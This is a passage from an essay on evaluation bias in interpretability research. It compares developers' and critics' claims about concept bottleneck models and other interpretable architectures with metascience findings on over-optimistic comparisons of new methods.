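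If the argument is right, popular designs should also do no better than neglected ones under later, stronger tests, but nobody seems to have made that comparison. The available cases are mixed. Researchers kept using concept accuracy as a standard measure for years after Mahinpei and colleagues had shown how concept scores leak, which fits the argument. But Elhage and colleagues found signs of SoLU's hidden features themselves and reported them in the original paper, so their methods were strong enough to reveal at least that problem.

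### Evidence from other fields

Boulesteix and colleagues used titles to select 59 articles on classification methods from 5,100 articles published in seven computational journals between 2010 and 2012. Of the 59, 55 compared at least two methods on real data. None of the 43 articles on new methods reported that the new method performed worse than its competitors. About a third claimed better performance in general, a third claimed similar performance with some other advantage, and a third claimed only similar performance.

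This pattern could arise even if every published figure were correct. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by chance, and the tenth gets one by adjusting the method to its data. Readers see only the last two papers. Boulesteix and colleagues call this a caricature and note that real examples are hard to give because the failures remain unpublished. Readers of papers on new architectures likewise rarely learn how many other designs failed.

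A newer method may also win because it is better. Buchka and colleagues separated progress from exaggeration by checking how the same pairs of methods compared in later papers by other teams. Across 27 papers on preparing data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA, the newer method's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher in the papers that introduced it than in the later ones.

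Many of these papers contained several smaller comparisons. When Buchka and colleagues counted those separately, the newer method won 83.2% of the comparisons by its own developers and 61.2% of the others, which narrowed the gap from 30 percentage points to 22. The developers had reported some failures that did not show in the overall rankings.

The person who collected the data knew which papers were neutral, which may have influenced how he read unclear graphs. The study also counted wins without considering their size. Still, the newer methods won well over half of the neutral comparisons, so they were probably better on average, though less consistently than their developers' papers suggested. The developers of an interpretable architecture could likewise exaggerate a real gain.

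Interpretability research differs from these fields in ways that could make the bias smaller or larger. Developers of CBMs have less freedom to choose their data, since so many use CUB, but more freedom to choose what counts as success. Both surveys also concern comparisons between methods, and a neutral ranking would not reveal a fault that all the methods share. Two CBMs could be ranked fairly on concept accuracy even if both recognized the species and inferred its attributes from that.

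### What critics stand to gain

Critics also make choices that favor their own methods, especially when they have a replacement to promote. Tapli and colleagues exposed a serious fault in linear CBMs and proposed their own framework, CBM-Suite. They compared its accuracy with the published results of two older designs, LaBo and the label-free CBM. For CBM-Suite, they used the best combination of image network and vision-language model they had found for each dataset. On CIFAR-100, it reached 92.50%, compared with 86.82% for LaBo and 65.13% for the label-free CBM.

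In their own results on ImageNet100, replacing a ResNet with a newer image network, Perception Encoder, raised the accuracy of their CBM from 89.16% to 95.84% when CLIP supplied the concept labels. A better image network could therefore account for the whole lead over LaBo on CIFAR-100. This does not weaken their earlier demonstration that a linear CBM works just as well with random strings, which does not depend on the comparison with LaBo.

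People who propose standards for others can have the same problem. Sanchez and Yu grade interpretability methods in five tiers. They took the core principles from the development of one method, the iterative random forest, which they then present as a gold standard. Their fourth tier requires tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, but they cite only three biological studies in judging that the iterative random forest addresses it, though they add that more are needed. Their advice to use blinded experts and decoys is still sound, but their favorable grade is not independent evidence for the method.

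Critical findings are probably selected too. A team that tests an architecture and finds nothing wrong has a less striking paper than a team that gets high accuracy from meaningless concepts. No survey seems to have measured this effect, but several critical papers rely on selected examples. Mahinpei and colleagues made their parity task deliberately extreme, and Margeloiu and colleagues showed saliency maps for only a few concepts. Drori found nodes that changed roles after pruning but did not measure how common they were.

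A single example can still settle some questions. One counterexample refutes the claim that sequential training prevents leakage, and one readable circuit shows that readable circuits are possible. But researchers need a random sample or a complete count to find out what usually happens, and both developers and critics overreach when they infer it from an example. Boulesteix and colleagues accept developers' comparisons as illustrations that a method is promising, but want other teams to do the actual comparison.

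Developers have also done some of what their critics ask. Elhage and colleagues rated their neurons in a blind test and later published a warning about their own measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on circuits fell short of a stricter test.

Outside tests sometimes favor the developers. Drori's replication and the tests of single weights by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim both gave some support to weight-sparse training.

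### Independent people or independent tests

Independent researchers who repeat a developer's test may also repeat its faults. When Drori repeated OpenAI's test, he too got small circuits that looked interpretable. He found the problems only when he changed the test. Elhage and colleagues found the hidden responses in their own design when they checked the output of the LayerNorm, so in both cases the new test mattered more than who ran it.

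Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, studied two pairs of methods, each pair built for the same task in biology. They evaluated each method under the test design that the other method's developers had chosen, and three of the four methods did worse. They also swapped the datasets, competing methods and evaluation criteria one at a time, and traced most of the decline to the datasets.

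One pair of methods sorted cancer patients into subtypes. Both groups of developers used the same public archive, but one tested its method on 34 datasets against three competing methods, while the other used 10 datasets and nine competitors. Even for the ten cancer types that both groups covered, the data differed, mainly because the developers had processed them differently. CBM research has a similar problem with the CUB dataset, on which models look much better with by-class labels than with by-instance ones.

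The same outside team ran all of these tests, so differences between teams cannot explain why the results changed with the design. However, the original developers had chosen the designs, perhaps partly because their methods did well on them. Nießl and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise and field of application also matter. The sample included only four methods, which were unusual because their developers had published working code for their results. Most of the other papers the team considered lacked such code.

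On this evidence, an independent test design matters more than independent people for finding a fault. But developers have less reason than outsiders to choose a new test or to publish a bad result. Outsiders, though, may set up an unfamiliar method badly and blame the method for the result.

Open competitions can let developers apply their skill to a fixed test that others designed. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, recalls talks on programs that align short DNA sequences. Each speaker's results ranked the speaker's own program first and another program, Bowtie, second. The post concludes that Bowtie was the best. It contrasts these talks with the DREAM challenges in systems biology, where organizers fix the assessment and developers submit their methods.

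Organizers could run a similar challenge for interpretable architectures and draw the neurons, concepts or prompts only after developers had submitted their finished models, so that developers could not choose the examples. Developers would still have an incentive to optimize for the organizers' chosen measure if it stayed the same from year to year, so the organizers would need to keep adding new kinds of test.
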